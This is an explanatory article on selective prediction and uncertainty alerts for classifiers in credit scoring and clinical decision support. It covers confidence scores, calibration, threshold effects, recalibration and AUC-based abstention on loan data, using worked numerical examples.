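# Selective prediction and uncertainty alerts when classifiers are confidently wrong: credit scoring and clinical decision support

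## Abstention, alerts and confident errors

A classifier is a statistical model that sorts cases into categories. Banks use classifiers to separate loan applicants who will probably repay from those who will probably default. Hospitals use them to identify patients who have, or may soon develop, a condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Because every classifier makes mistakes, designers often add a safeguard. When a prediction looks unreliable, the system either withholds it and hands the case to a person, or shows it with a warning. Withholding some predictions is called selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) cites work on it from 1970. The safeguard relies on a score that should separate reliable predictions from unreliable ones, so it misses wrong predictions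 whose scores mark them as reliable.

### From a record to a label

A binary classifier takes a record, such as an applicant's income, years in the current job and missed payments, and returns the probability p of an event, here default. Logistic regression, a common method, multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the products to get z, and converts z into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Credit scorecards similarly add up points. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter with text dating from 2007 in the US deposit insurer's manual for bank examiners, describes applicants earning points for length of employment, time at their present address and income. The bank then compares the total with a cut-off based on how much risk it is willing to take.

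With a cut-off of 0.5 on p, the predicted probability of default, an applicant with p = 0.08 is labelled "will repay" and one with p = 0.7 "will default". If these probabilities are accurate, the first label has a 92% chance of being right and the second a 70% chance. This chance is max(p, 1 − p), the larger of p and 1 − p, and it is commonly used as the confidence score, which ranks predictions from least to most trustworthy. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use the equivalent score for neural networks, which they call "softmax response". They point out that for this purpose the score need not be a true probability, as long as it puts predictions in the right order.

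When the cut-off is not 0.5, max(p, 1 − p) can give the confidence in the opposite label. Suppose a hospital labels every patient with p above 0.1 "at risk". A patient with p = 0.2 gets that label, which has a 0.2 chance of being right, but the formula gives 0.8. For any cut-off, the probability that a label is right equals the true probability of the event if the label is positive, and one minus that probability if it is negative (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*).

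A selective classifier adds a threshold on the confidence score. It labels cases at or above the threshold and abstains on the rest. The right threshold depends on costs, and a classic result called Chow's rule gives a formula for it. Coverage is the share of cases the system labels, and selective risk is the error rate among those labels. Suppose a bank scores 1,000 applications with a confidence threshold of 0.9. If 700 pass and 28 of those are mislabelled, coverage is 70% and selective risk is 4%. If the classifier would have mislabelled 88 of the full 1,000, abstention sends 60 of those errors to people who may catch them and leaves 28 confident errors in the automatic stream. Abstention works well here because the errors cluster at low confidence, which is not guaranteed. Selective risk can also weight errors by their cost. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*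 (2024) explains that the plain error rate is the special case in which every error costs the same.

### A loan and a diagnosis

In lending, abstention usually means a referral to an underwriter, the employee who judges an application by hand. *TOTAL Scorecard*, a page from the US housing department (HUD), describes a large working example. Lenders must run nearly all new applications for federally insured mortgages through the department's scorecard, which returns "Accept" or "Refer". The government will normally insure a loan rated "Accept" without a manual underwriting review, but an underwriter must review any application rated "Refer". Lenders may not approve or refuse anyone on the scorecard's output alone.

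HUD does not present "Refer" as a measure of the scorecard's uncertainty, though, and a system that referred every applicant with a high estimated risk would have the same two outputs. The score limits defined in Open Risk Manual's *Referral Bands* are closer to selective prediction, because cases that fall within them go to manual review instead of being decided automatically. A typical band would sit between the clear approvals and the clear refusals. Banks can also refer applicants when two scores disagree. FDIC describes lenders that use one score from the application and another from a credit bureau, each with its own cut-off. An applicant who passes one and fails the other falls into a "gray area", and the bank needs records of past losses for each combination of scores to decide how to handle these cases.

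Diagnosis is different because the clinician must still care for the patient if the model abstains. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue that medical models should be able to return "I don't know" when uncertainty is high, so that the clinician looks again, asks a colleague or orders another laboratory test. The model can still display its estimate, since abstention in their sense indicates how much weight the estimate deserves. By their count, four of the most cited medical machine-learning models published since 2016 had no way to abstain like this.

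Some hospital proposals do resemble the loan workflow. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) uses MIMIC-IV, a research collection of hospital records, to sketch a triage system for prior authorization (the approval an insurer gives before treatment). Encounters above a confidence threshold go straight to a pathway, and the rest go to manual clinical review. At a threshold of 0.8, the system routes 3% of encounters automatically with 93% accuracy; at 0.95, it routes 0.9% with 98.6% accuracy. Out of 10,000 encounters, the 0.8 threshold would spare staff about 300 reviews, but about 21 of those encounters would go to the wrong pathway without review.

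Hospitals also use event alarms, which warn that a bad outcome is likely, however reliable the prediction is. These go off when p is high. An uncertainty alert warns that the prediction may be unreliable. With the usual confidence score, it goes off when p is near the middle of its range. The table shows both for four imaginary patients, with thresholds chosen for illustration.

| Estimated risk of sepsis, p | Confidence score | Uncertainty alert (confidence below 0.8) | Event alarm (p of 0.6 or more) |
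|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | no | no |
| 45% | 0.55 | yes | no |
| 70% | 0.70 | yes | yes |
| 95% | 0.95 | no | yes |

A patient with a predicted sepsis risk of 1% triggers neither the sepsis alert nor the uncertainty alert. If she does have sepsis, the model has confidently missed it, and the software gives staff no reason to check on her. The uncertainty alert would catch her only if its confidence threshold were above 0.99, which in most wards would flag many other patients too. When the model gives a 95% risk to a patient without sepsis, the alert at least brings someone to the bedside, who may notice the error. A bank has no such check when it refuses an applicant because of a confident but wrong prediction of default, since it never learns that he would have repaid the loan.

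### Where confident errors come from

Some confident errors happen by chance, without any fault in the model. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each of 500 borrowers a default probability of p = 2%, about 10 of them will default. Each of those defaults is a confident error, because the model labelled all 500 borrowers "will repay" with confidence 0.98. In the bank example above, 28 errors among 700 answers is the number expected from a calibrated model with an average confidence of 96%. If the average confidence was 99%, only about 7 errors would be expected, and the other 21 would need an explanation.

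One possible explanation for confident errors is general overconfidence, where predicted probabilities are consistently too close to 0% or 100%. A model might predict a 2% chance of default for borrowers who default 5% of the time, and 98% for those who default 90% of the time. When cases the model never saw in training are grouped by predicted probability, an overconfident model shows more defaults than predicted in the low groups and fewer in the high ones. The FDIC expects banks to compare actual and expected performance in this way at regular intervals.

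That check can miss a group for which the model is overconfident. Suppose 1,000 patients have p = 2% and 20 develop the condition, so calibration looks perfect. But 900 of the patients had a true risk of 1% and accounted for 9 cases, while the other 100 had a true risk of 11% and accounted for 11. The confidence score is 0.98 for everyone, so any threshold treats the two groups alike. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a single threshold assumes confidence is equally accurate for all cases, and that separate local thresholds can help where it is not. A confidence score may even be higher for the riskier group. Rabanser and Papernot use "ranking error" to mean the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases, which happens when confident errors are mixed in with correct answers. The FDIC describes a similar problem in lending, where applicants at a certain score carry far more risk than the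 model estimated and the bank discovers this only after it holds their accounts.

To find such a group, an analyst has to think of the right way to break down the results, whether by age, loan type, ward or something else. The groups soon become too small to support a conclusion. If the model implied 2 cases among 100 patients and 11 occurred, the difference is unlikely to be chance. But one case among 10 patients is almost no evidence, since a true risk of 2% would produce at least one case in a group that size about 18% of the time.

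Under distribution shift, a model calibrated on data from its first hospital, or on last year's loans, is no longer calibrated on data from a new hospital or on this year's loans. Kompa and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, where the mix of patients changes but patients with the same record have the same risk as before, from label shift, where the frequency of the outcome changes but patients with a given outcome look the same as before. Comparing old and new records can reveal a new mix of patients before any outcomes are known, but it is little use when the relationship between record and outcome has changed. In a recession, for example, applicants with unremarkable files may default more often than applicants with the same kind of file did two years earlier, and a lender can detect this only from the defaults.

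Wrong labels can also distort the count of confident errors, in either direction. A clerk may record a paid loan as a default, or a discharge summary may omit a sepsis that the patient had. If the mistake is in the test data, a correct prediction can be counted as a confident error. If the same mistake is common in the training data too, the model learns to reproduce it, and its real misses are counted as successes. A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated to a hospital's records and still be wrong about its patients. Distinguishing label errors from model errors requires checking the outcome again, for example through an independent chart review by people who have not seen the model's output.

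A lender can conclude very little from one default at p = 2%. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the borrower belongs to a group whose true risk is 10%. A default is five times as likely in that group, so it should raise the 1% to just under 5%. General overconfidence or shift could explain the default just as well, and chance remains the most likely explanation. Twenty-five defaults among 500 such borrowers are much stronger evidence of a problem, because the model implied 10, with a standard deviation of about 3, and the excess is nearly five times that. This calculation assumes that borrowers default independently of each other, which is not true in a downturn. An excess of defaults also shows only that something is wrong with the probabilities or the records, and the lender needs the breakdowns, dates and second reviews to find out which.

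### Chance and ignorance

The distinction machine learning researchers draw between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty helps explain why max(p, 1 − p) gives no warning of many of these faults. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) translates the terms as "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge". Aleatoric uncertainty is the chance in the outcome itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing enough. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin, but a dictionary can remove only the uncertainty about the word.

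A single probability does not show how much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin of completely unknown bias. Averaging over all the possible biases gives a probability of one half for heads, the same as for the fair coin. The same problem occurs at extreme probabilities, where it does more harm. Suppose two borrowers each have an estimated 2% probability of default, and so a confidence score of 0.98. One estimate is based on 5,000 similar borrowers, 100 of whom defaulted, and the other on 50, one of whom defaulted. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate may be off, is about 0.2 percentage points for the first and 2 points for the second. Even if the true default rate were 6%, a sample of 50 loans would contain one default or none about one time in five.

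Kompa and colleagues show the effect on real patients. They fitted a logistic regression to each of 1,000 resampled versions of a heart-disease dataset and compared how much the estimated risk varied for two people. One had an estimated risk of 55%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points across the models. The other had an estimated risk of 65%, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. The usual confidence score is higher for the second person (0.65 against 0.55), even though that estimate is less stable. Refitting captures only uncertainty about the weights, because all 1,000 models were logistic regressions on the same kind of data and a mistake common to all of them would not show up as disagreement.

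Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for abstaining. In ambiguity rejection, the model abstains in regions where it cannot recover the right relationship, either because the classes overlap or because the model has the wrong form, such as a straight boundary where the real one curves. In novelty rejection, it abstains on cases too unlike the training data, whether because of a broken sensor, a rare condition or a changed population. Logistic regression and most other classifiers that learn only the boundary between classes support ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection, because they do not learn which records are common.

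A logistic regression can become more confident when a patient's data are unfamiliar. If the sum z is −4, the predicted risk is 1.8%. If an unfamiliar value pushes the sum to −8, far beyond anything in the training data, the predicted risk drops to 0.03% and the confidence score rises from 0.98 to 0.9997. Kompa and colleagues write that a properly calibrated model should report high uncertainty for values outside the range of its training data. This is a reasonable aim, but calibrating a model on familiar patients does not achieve it.

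The two kinds of uncertainty are also not fully separate. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one feature but can be told apart once a second is added, so what looked like chance was missing information. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues that what counts as reducible depends on what counts as knowledge. More data does not always reduce ignorance either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of data from a model's ordinary use removes the uncertainty, but one observation obtained another way removes all of it. A lender is in a similar position with the applicants it refuses, because it sees repayments only from those it approves.

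Measuring aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately is harder still. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites results in which estimators of the two were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting where human annotators disagree. A vendor who shows an "epistemic" figure next to each prediction still has to test that figure on patients or borrowers unlike those in the training data.

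## When a stricter confidence threshold lowers error, and when it raises it

Raising the confidence threshold sends more cases to people and can either lower or raise the error rate among the predictions that stay automatic, though most designers expect it to fall. The number of automatic errors cannot rise, because a stricter threshold only removes cases. But if it removes a larger share of the correct predictions than of the wrong ones, the error rate among the remaining cases goes up. A bank that tightens its threshold after a bad quarter can then be paying for more manual reviews while a larger share of its automatic decisions is wrong.

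### The condition for a stricter threshold to help

In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Ronald Doku proves that raising the threshold never lowers selective accuracy if and only if no band of scores is more accurate than all the cases above it taken together. Selective accuracy is the share of accepted cases that the system labels correctly, which equals one minus the selective risk.

The proof rests on one equation. Take a lower threshold t and a higher threshold u. The cases accepted at t are the cases accepted at u plus a band of cases with scores from t up to, but not including, u. The accuracy at t is therefore a weighted average:

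accuracy at t = w × (accuracy at u) + (1 − w) × (accuracy in the band)

Here w is the coverage at u divided by the coverage at t. Suppose the band is no more accurate than the cases above it. The average then mixes the accuracy at u with something equal or lower, so the accuracy at t cannot exceed the accuracy at u. If this holds for every pair of thresholds, accuracy never falls as the threshold rises. Now suppose that some band is more accurate than everything above it. The average then lies above the accuracy at u, and a system that moves its threshold from t to u loses accuracy. (The theorem as printed includes u in the band, but the proof leaves it out. That matters for scorecards, where many applicants share the same score.)

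A simpler requirement is that a case with a higher score never has a lower chance of being labelled correctly. This guarantees the condition but is stricter than necessary. Doku allows exceptions only if they have probability zero, but larger ones can be harmless too. Suppose three bands of equal size have accuracies of 99%, 80% and 85%, from most to least confident. The middle band is less accurate than the bottom one, yet selective accuracy still rises from 88% to 89.5% to 99% as the threshold moves up. To test the condition, an analyst should therefore compare each band with everything above it, not only with the next band up.

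### Ten thousand cases

In an invented example, a classifier has scored 10,000 cases. The most confident 2,000 contain 20 errors, the next 5,000 contain 184, the next 2,000 contain 240 and the last 1,000 contain 300. The error rate rises as confidence falls, from 1% to 3.7%, 12% and 30%, so each stricter threshold lowers the selective risk.

Now suppose that 300 of the 2,000 most confident cases belong to a group for which the classifier is overconfident, and that its predictions for this group are wrong 60% of the time. They could be applicants whose employer has just closed, or patients whose results came from a faulty analyser. The classifier makes 180 errors on this group and 17 on the other 1,700 cases, at the old rate of 1%. The top band now contains 197 errors instead of 20, and the other bands are unchanged.

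| Coverage | Cases referred | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Errors accepted with the group | Selective risk with the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 744 | 7.4% | 921 | 9.2% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 444 | 4.9% | 621 | 6.9% |
| 70% | 3,000 | 204 | 2.9% | 381 | 5.4% |
| 20% | 8,000 | 20 | 1.0% | 197 | 9.9% |

With the group present, referring the least confident 30% of cases still lowers the selective risk, from 9.2% to 5.4%. But the strictest threshold, at 20% coverage, now has the highest risk of the four, 9.8%, which is worse than using no threshold. The top confidence band is only 90.2% accurate, compared with 96.3% for the second band, so moving from 70% to 20% coverage discards the more accurate predictions.

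A smaller group would still cause most of the damage. About 91 such cases, less than 1% of the total, are enough to make 20% coverage riskier than 70% coverage. About 273 are enough to make 20% coverage riskier than labelling every case automatically.

Moving the threshold from 70% to 20% coverage reduces the number of automatic errors from 381 to 197, so a manager who watches only that number would miss the problem. Reviewers have to look at 5,000 more cases, and the classifier is wrong on 184 of them. None of these thresholds sends reviewers any cases from the overconfident group.

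Detecting the reversal requires many cases with known outcomes. In a test set of 200 cases with the same proportions, the top band would have about 4 errors in 40 cases (10%), and the second band about 4 in 100 (4%). Chance could easily produce that difference in error rates. A stricter threshold leaves fewer test cases above it, so there is least evidence about the error rate at the confidence levels where designers expect the most reliability.

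### Hospital encounters and film ratings

The condition often holds on real data. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* divides the 10,000 MIMIC-IV encounters from its triage example into five confidence bands. The share assigned to the right care pathway rises from 23% in the lowest band to 94% in the highest, without falling between any two consecutive bands. Selective accuracy also keeps rising up to the strictest threshold tested, 0.95. But the top band holds only 233 encounters, so a small overconfident group inside it could go unnoticed.

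In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) had six language models check scientific claims and answer biomedical questions. They similarly found that abstaining on low-confidence answers substantially reduced error at moderate coverage. Their confidence score came from a separate model that estimated how strongly the available evidence supported or contradicted each part of an answer, rather than from the language models' own probabilities.

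Doku's clearest example of a stricter threshold raising error comes from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The model learned from earlier ratings and predicted later ones. Its confidence score was the number of earlier ratings by the user or of the film, whichever was smaller. Because the predictions were numbers of stars, not labels, *The Confidence Gate Theorem* measures the typical size of the error (the root mean square error) instead of an error rate. Dropping the least confident 10% of predictions reduced this error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping the least confident 25% raised it to 1.035, which was worse than keeping everything. These changes are small, but 1.035 is above the range of 1.024 to 1.028 that resulted from dropping predictions at random.

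The same kind of score worked when the difficulty was a lack of data. In a test on users who were not in the training data, with confidence measured by the number of ratings for the film, the error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 as the system abstained more. According to Doku, a count measures how much the model has learned about a user or film, which helps when data are scarce. But a count doesn't show whether tastes have changed, and the model may rely most on outdated information for the users and films with the longest histories.

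A lender could make the same mistake if it trusted predictions more for its most common types of loan, since a long record from good years is weak evidence about a recession. This is only an analogy, because the confidence score max(p, 1 − p) is not a count of past cases. According to the paper, its evidence of failure under changing conditions comes mainly from this one dataset. In the same test, disagreement among five retrained models gave a much better ranking than the count, though still imperfect.

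A reversal can also come from a badly designed score. On Criteo advertising data, a score with hand-chosen weights produced a "low confidence" tier in which 9.3% of sessions led to a purchase or similar response, compared with 6.9% in the "medium" tier. Logistic regression on the same features ordered the tiers correctly. So a failed test is a reason to check the score's design before concluding that conditions have changed.

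### The gap to a perfect ranking

A high selective risk can come from the classifier or from the order in which the system accepts its predictions, and the risk alone does not show which. To separate the two, Rabanser and Papernot compare the system with a perfect ranking, which would place every correct prediction above every wrong one. In the original version of the 10,000-case example, the classifier is right 92.6% of the time, so with a perfect ranking it would make no errors at any coverage up to 92.6%. Beyond that point, the best possible accuracy is the overall accuracy divided by the coverage, or about 97.4% at 95% coverage. At 70% coverage, a perfect ranking would have no errors, so the system's gap from it is the whole selective risk of 2.9 percentage points.

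No real score could close this gap completely, because some outcomes depend on chance. Rabanser and Papernot's contribution is an upper bound on the gap, made up of five terms:

- Bayes noise is the error that would remain even if every accepted case had the best possible label.
- Approximation error is the extra error from a model that picks the less probable label.
- Ranking error compares the accepted cases with an equal number chosen in order of their true chance of being right, and measures the accuracy lost.
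- Sampling error comes from measuring the system on a limited test set, and shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases.
- The last term covers training that stopped short of the best fit, and distribution shift.

The terms overlap, so they do not divide the gap into separate shares. A case that should have gone to a person but was accepted can count once as noise or a wrong label and again as a ranking error. Rabanser and Papernot also note that one change, such as a more flexible model, can reduce several terms at once. Their printed formula for approximation error equals zero whenever the classifier predicts the positive class, even if that prediction is usually wrong, so the bound can fail as written. Their definitions in words do not have this problem.

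Ranking error is still useful by itself, as the 10,000-case example shows. If every case has the average error rate of its band, except for the 300 in the overconfident group, a ranking by true chance of being right would put those 300 last. At 20% coverage, it would accept the other 1,700 cases from the top band and 300 from the second band, for a selective risk of 1.4%. The actual risk is 9.9%, so about 8.5 percentage points are ranking error. At 70% coverage, the actual risk is 5.4%, and only 2.1 points of it are ranking error, because the same 300 overconfident cases are a smaller share of the accepted predictions.

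Rabanser and Papernot tested how shift affects the gap, using photographs and medical images. CIFAR-10C contains small photographs damaged in 15 ways, such as blur, fog and digital noise, at five levels of severity. Camelyon17 contains tissue images for detecting cancer, and its test images come from a different hospital than its training images. The gap grew as the damage to the photographs became more severe, and it also grew with the change of hospital. In their interpretation, abstention "no longer isolates easy inputs".

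A wider gap alone is not enough evidence for the second half of that interpretation. If every band in the original 10,000-case example had twice as many errors, the gap at 70% coverage would double to 5.8 points, but the ranking would not change. A hospital that sees the gap widen on new patients should therefore check whether the error rate has risen among high-confidence cases relative to the rest, or has risen everywhere. A stricter threshold can still help if the model has become worse everywhere, but it may raise the error rate if the high-confidence cases have lost ground to the rest.

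### What recalibration can and cannot fix

The usual remedy for overconfidence is recalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities after training to match observed frequencies. If the adjustment keeps the confidence scores in the same order, the 70% of cases with the highest scores stay the same. A bank that accepts the model's predictions for only those cases makes the same errors as before.

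The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw output by a positive constant T. In the logistic regression described earlier, the raw output is the sum z, also called the logit, and the probability becomes p = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)). The opposite outcome has probability 1 − p = 1/(1 + e^(z/T)). The larger of the two is the one with the negative exponent, so the confidence score is:

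max(p, 1 − p) = 1/(1 + e^(−|z|/T))

The confidence score increases with |z|, the distance of z from zero, whatever the value of T. Dividing by T therefore does not change how cases rank by confidence. It also does not change their labels when the cut-off is 0.5, because the label then depends only on whether z is positive or negative. For example, cases with z = 2 and z = −3 have confidence scores of 0.88 and 0.95. With T = 2 the scores drop to 0.73 and 0.82, but the second case still ranks above the first.

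With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which two cases have confidences of 0.58 and 0.51, which become 0.41 and 0.43 at T = 3. The order reverses because the first case has two weak alternatives to its top label, while the second has a single strong one. They think such swaps are rare and the possible improvement is small.

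Some methods for two classes also add a constant to z, which can change the order as well. Suppose one applicant has a 3% predicted probability of default and another has 96%. Their confidence scores are 0.97 for "will repay" and 0.96 for "will default". If the lender finds that defaults are more common than predicted and adds 1 to every z, the scores become 0.92 and 0.98. This moves predicted defaulters up relative to predicted repayers. But the order among applicants who keep the label "will repay" does not change, so a risky group wrongly scored among the safest applicants stays there.

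An adjustment that uses only p cannot separate cases with the same p, such as the high-risk and low-risk patients in the earlier example, who all had an estimated risk of 2%.

Isotonic regression, by contrast, fits a rising series of steps, so it cannot give the second band in the 10,000-case example more confidence than the top band, although the second band is more accurate. If each band had a single score, isotonic regression would merge the two and give all 7,000 cases a confidence of 94.6%. A system set to 20% coverage would then have to pick 2,000 of them at random, with an expected selective risk of 5.4%. That is better than 9.9%, but it is the same risk as at 70% coverage, with 5,000 more cases referred. Merging scores also discards useful information where the original order was right. For this reason, Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning, another method that creates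 ties.

They also tested recalibration on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, using three neural networks of different sizes. For each network, they measured how closely stated confidence matched actual accuracy, and the gap to a perfect ranking, averaged over all coverages. Temperature scaling consistently improved the match but left the gap largely unchanged. Ensembles of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because averaging their predictions changed the order of the cases. Temperature scaling can also reorder cases when there are many classes, but not in a two-class model for default or sepsis with a cut-off of 0.5.

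Recalibration fixes a threshold stated as a probability. Suppose a hospital accepts predictions with a confidence of at least 0.95 because it will tolerate up to a 5% chance of error on each. If the model is overconfident and its logits are all twice as large as they should be, a stated confidence of 0.95 means a true chance of only 81%. Temperature scaling with T = 2 corrects this. The 0.95 threshold then admits only cases that previously had a stated confidence of at least 0.997, so the system accepts fewer cases and makes fewer errors among them. Raising the original model's threshold to 0.997 would have had the same effect. If the hospital had instead decided to refer the least confident 30% of patients, recalibration would not have changed which patients it referred.

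The same correction can change labels when the cut-off is not 0.5. A patient with p = 8% falls below a cut-off of 10%, but with T = 2 the estimate rises to 23% and the patient is labelled "at risk". For a hospital that sets its cut-off by weighing missed cases against false alarms, these label changes may be the main benefit of recalibration.

Updating thresholds as conditions change did not help on the film ratings. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* describes a test that split the later ratings into four consecutive blocks and used each block to reset the threshold for the next. With 15% abstention, the average error was 1.032 with resetting and 1.028 with a fixed threshold. The whole difference came from the first block, which had no earlier block to set its threshold, and the results for the other three were almost identical. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that resetting thresholds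 does harm, but better evidence that it cannot repair a poor ranking.

### When no confidence threshold gives the best rule

A confidence threshold may be the wrong kind of rule, wherever it is set. In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) proposed learning two functions together, one to label cases and one to decide when to abstain. As Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) summarise the reason in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, thresholding confidence is in general suboptimal unless the classifier is the Bayes classifier, the ideal classifier that uses the true probability of each outcome.

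A simple case, adapted from *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023), shows the problem. In the paper's example, one line separates two classes and another marks off a region where both labels are equally likely. In this version, a clinic tests 1,000 patients, half of whom have some condition. If a blood sample is fresh, a reading above zero means the patient has the condition, and a reading below zero means the patient does not. Half the samples have spoiled, and their readings are unrelated to the condition. The classifier labels patients by whether the reading is above or below zero, and its confidence increases with the distance from zero.

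If fresh and spoiled samples have the same spread of readings, every confidence threshold accepts equal shares of both. The labels are always right for fresh samples and right half the time for spoiled ones, so a quarter of the accepted labels are wrong however strict the threshold is. Referring all the spoiled samples instead would leave 500 patients, all with correct labels.

If a wrong label carries a penalty of 1 and a referral a penalty of 0.2, the total penalty is 250 for labelling everyone and 200 for referring everyone. Any confidence threshold gives a total between 200 and 250. Referring only the patients with spoiled samples reduces it to 100.

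The clinic may even have recorded which samples spoiled, the information a good abstention rule needs. An ordinary logistic regression would still not use this record, because spoilage does not make the condition more or less likely. If the readings are spread evenly around zero, the model gives spoilage a weight of zero, and both z and the confidence score depend on the reading alone. A more flexible model could learn that the reading matters only when the sample is fresh, and its confidence would then drop for spoiled samples.

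The classifier's labels in this example are already the best possible, since no rule based on these records can do better than a guess for a spoiled sample. Even with the best labels, a confidence threshold is optimal only if the confidence score reflects the true chance that each label is right, which is 100% for the fresh samples and 50% for the spoiled ones.

Only the order of the scores has to be right, though. *Learning to predict with a guaranteed error*, a project page on selective classifiers, describes a way to learn a correctly ordered score from examples.

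Cortes and colleagues report that their algorithms, which learn the abstention rule together with the classifier, notably outperformed the best existing confidence-based method. But any such rule has to learn from past errors, and a lender has no examples of the errors a new recession will cause until borrowers begin to default.

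## Tests on credit data

Loan data are a hard test for abstention because most borrowers repay, defaults take months to appear, and lenders never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, tested several ways of abstaining on six loan datasets. In one of them, GiveMe, 6.7% of borrowers ran into financial distress within two years. A model that labelled every borrower "will repay" would be right 93.3% of the time but would identify no defaulters. If it also gave everyone a 6.7% probability of default, it would be calibrated, and its confidence score would be 0.933 for every defaulter. The classifier actually tested, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees. It was barely more accurate than this simple model, at 93.8% when it made predictions for 99% of cases.

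Five of the six datasets, all except LendingClub, count a default only if it happens within a fixed period of between two months and two years. A short period gives a lender earlier evidence, but a borrower who stops paying just after it ends still counts as a success. With a two-year period, nobody can yet know the error rate on this year's loans.

### Refusals that leave no trace

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan. The lender's system automatically approves 8,500, refers 1,000 to an underwriter and automatically refuses 500, all of whom it gave a default probability of at least 90%. Of those approved, 170 default, while 200 of those refused would have repaid.

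The lender sees 170 errors among 8,500 approvals, or 2%. The true selective risk is 370 errors in 9,000 automatic decisions, or 4.1%. More than half of these confident errors are refusals. The 500 refused applicants have no outcomes, so the lender cannot see which refusals were wrong, and retraining alone does not help.

The measured error rate can even fall while the system gets worse. If the lender also refuses the 500 riskiest people it used to approve, 50 of whom would have defaulted, it sees 120 defaults among 8,000 approvals, or 1.5%. But it has turned away another 450 people who would have repaid, so the true selective risk has risen to 8.6%.

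A lender can check the model's predictions for refused applicants by lending to a few of them, chosen at random. If 20 of the original 500 got loans, about 8 would repay, compared with the 2 at most that the model predicted. If the model were right, a result like that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. The lender would knowingly take on about 12 defaults to run this test.

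Public loan data have the same gap, because all six datasets describe people who already had a loan or a credit card. Researchers can use these data to count the good payers a new model would refuse, but only among people an earlier lender had accepted.

### Referring by confidence or by rank

Credit analysts often judge a score by how well it ranks borrowers. The usual measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen repayer. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Pugnana and Ruggieri looked for the abstention rule that, at a given coverage, gives the highest AUC on the accepted cases.

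An ordinary confidence threshold does badly on this measure when defaults are rare. It withholds predictions for applicants with p near 0.5, who are the riskiest applicants when most have a p of a few percent. On GiveMe, withholding the least confident 1% of cases lowered the share of defaulters among the rest from 6.7% to 6.3%, so roughly half of the withheld cases must have been defaulters. In a later summary of the work, Pugnana and Ruggieri suggest that this tendency to reject the minority class explains the poor AUC of the usual methods. The remaining defaulters are those who look most like good payers, so they are the hardest to rank.

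Their alternative uses the fact that AUC is an average, taken over defaulters, of the share of repayers ranked below each one. Removing a defaulter with a below-average share therefore raises the AUC. Removing a repayer also raises it if the share of defaulters ranked above him is below the AUC. Because the lender does not know in advance who will default, the method looks for a band of scores in which removing either kind of borrower raises the AUC.

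For example, with 10,000 loans, 700 defaulters and an AUC of 0.87, the upper end of the band is the 8,091st lowest score. That rank is the AUC times the share of repayers times the number of loans (0.87 × 0.93 × 10,000). The lower end is the score that about 87% of the defaulters exceed, which here might be the 6,000th lowest. The method centres the withheld cases on the midpoint of the band. At 75% coverage it withholds 2,500 cases, from about the 5,795th to the 8,295th lowest score, and keeps the applicants who look safest and the 1,705 who look riskiest.

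Pugnana and Ruggieri give two versions. PlugInAUC finds the band on loans set aside for the purpose. AUCross avoids setting loans aside by splitting the training data into five parts, training on four and scoring the fifth, and repeating this until every loan has a score from a model that wasn't trained on it. It finds the band from the pooled scores, then steadies the estimate by blending in results from two random halves of the data. Finally, it trains the classifier on all the training data.

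The table compares AUCross with a confidence threshold on the six loan datasets. Both are set to answer 75% of cases. In each pair, the confidence threshold's result comes first.

| Dataset | Defaulters among all cases | Defaulters among accepted cases | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub | 22.5% | 11.8% / 17.4% | 96.3% / 96.4% | 0.990 / 0.992 |
| GiveMe | 6.7% | 2.1% / 6.7% | 98.0% / 93.9% | 0.738 / 0.904 |
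| UCICredit | 22.1% | 14.3% / 23.9% | 87.2% / 80.6% | 0.695 / 0.809 |
| CSDS1 | 14.4% | 9.7% / 15.2% | 90.4% / 85.0% | 0.613 / 0.706 |
| CSDS2 | 1.8% | 1.5% / 1.9% | 98.6% / 98.1% | 0.536 / 0.635 |
| CSDS3 | 25.3% | 18.2% / 25.4% | 88.4% / 83.5% | 0.858 / 0.887 |

AUCross has the higher AUC on every dataset. On all six, it also comes within 0.008 of the best possible band, which Pugnana and Ruggieri found by trying every band with the outcomes known. The LendingClub AUCs, at 0.98 or more, are suspiciously far above those for the other loans, perhaps because some of the 65 inputs, such as payments received, date from after the loan was made.

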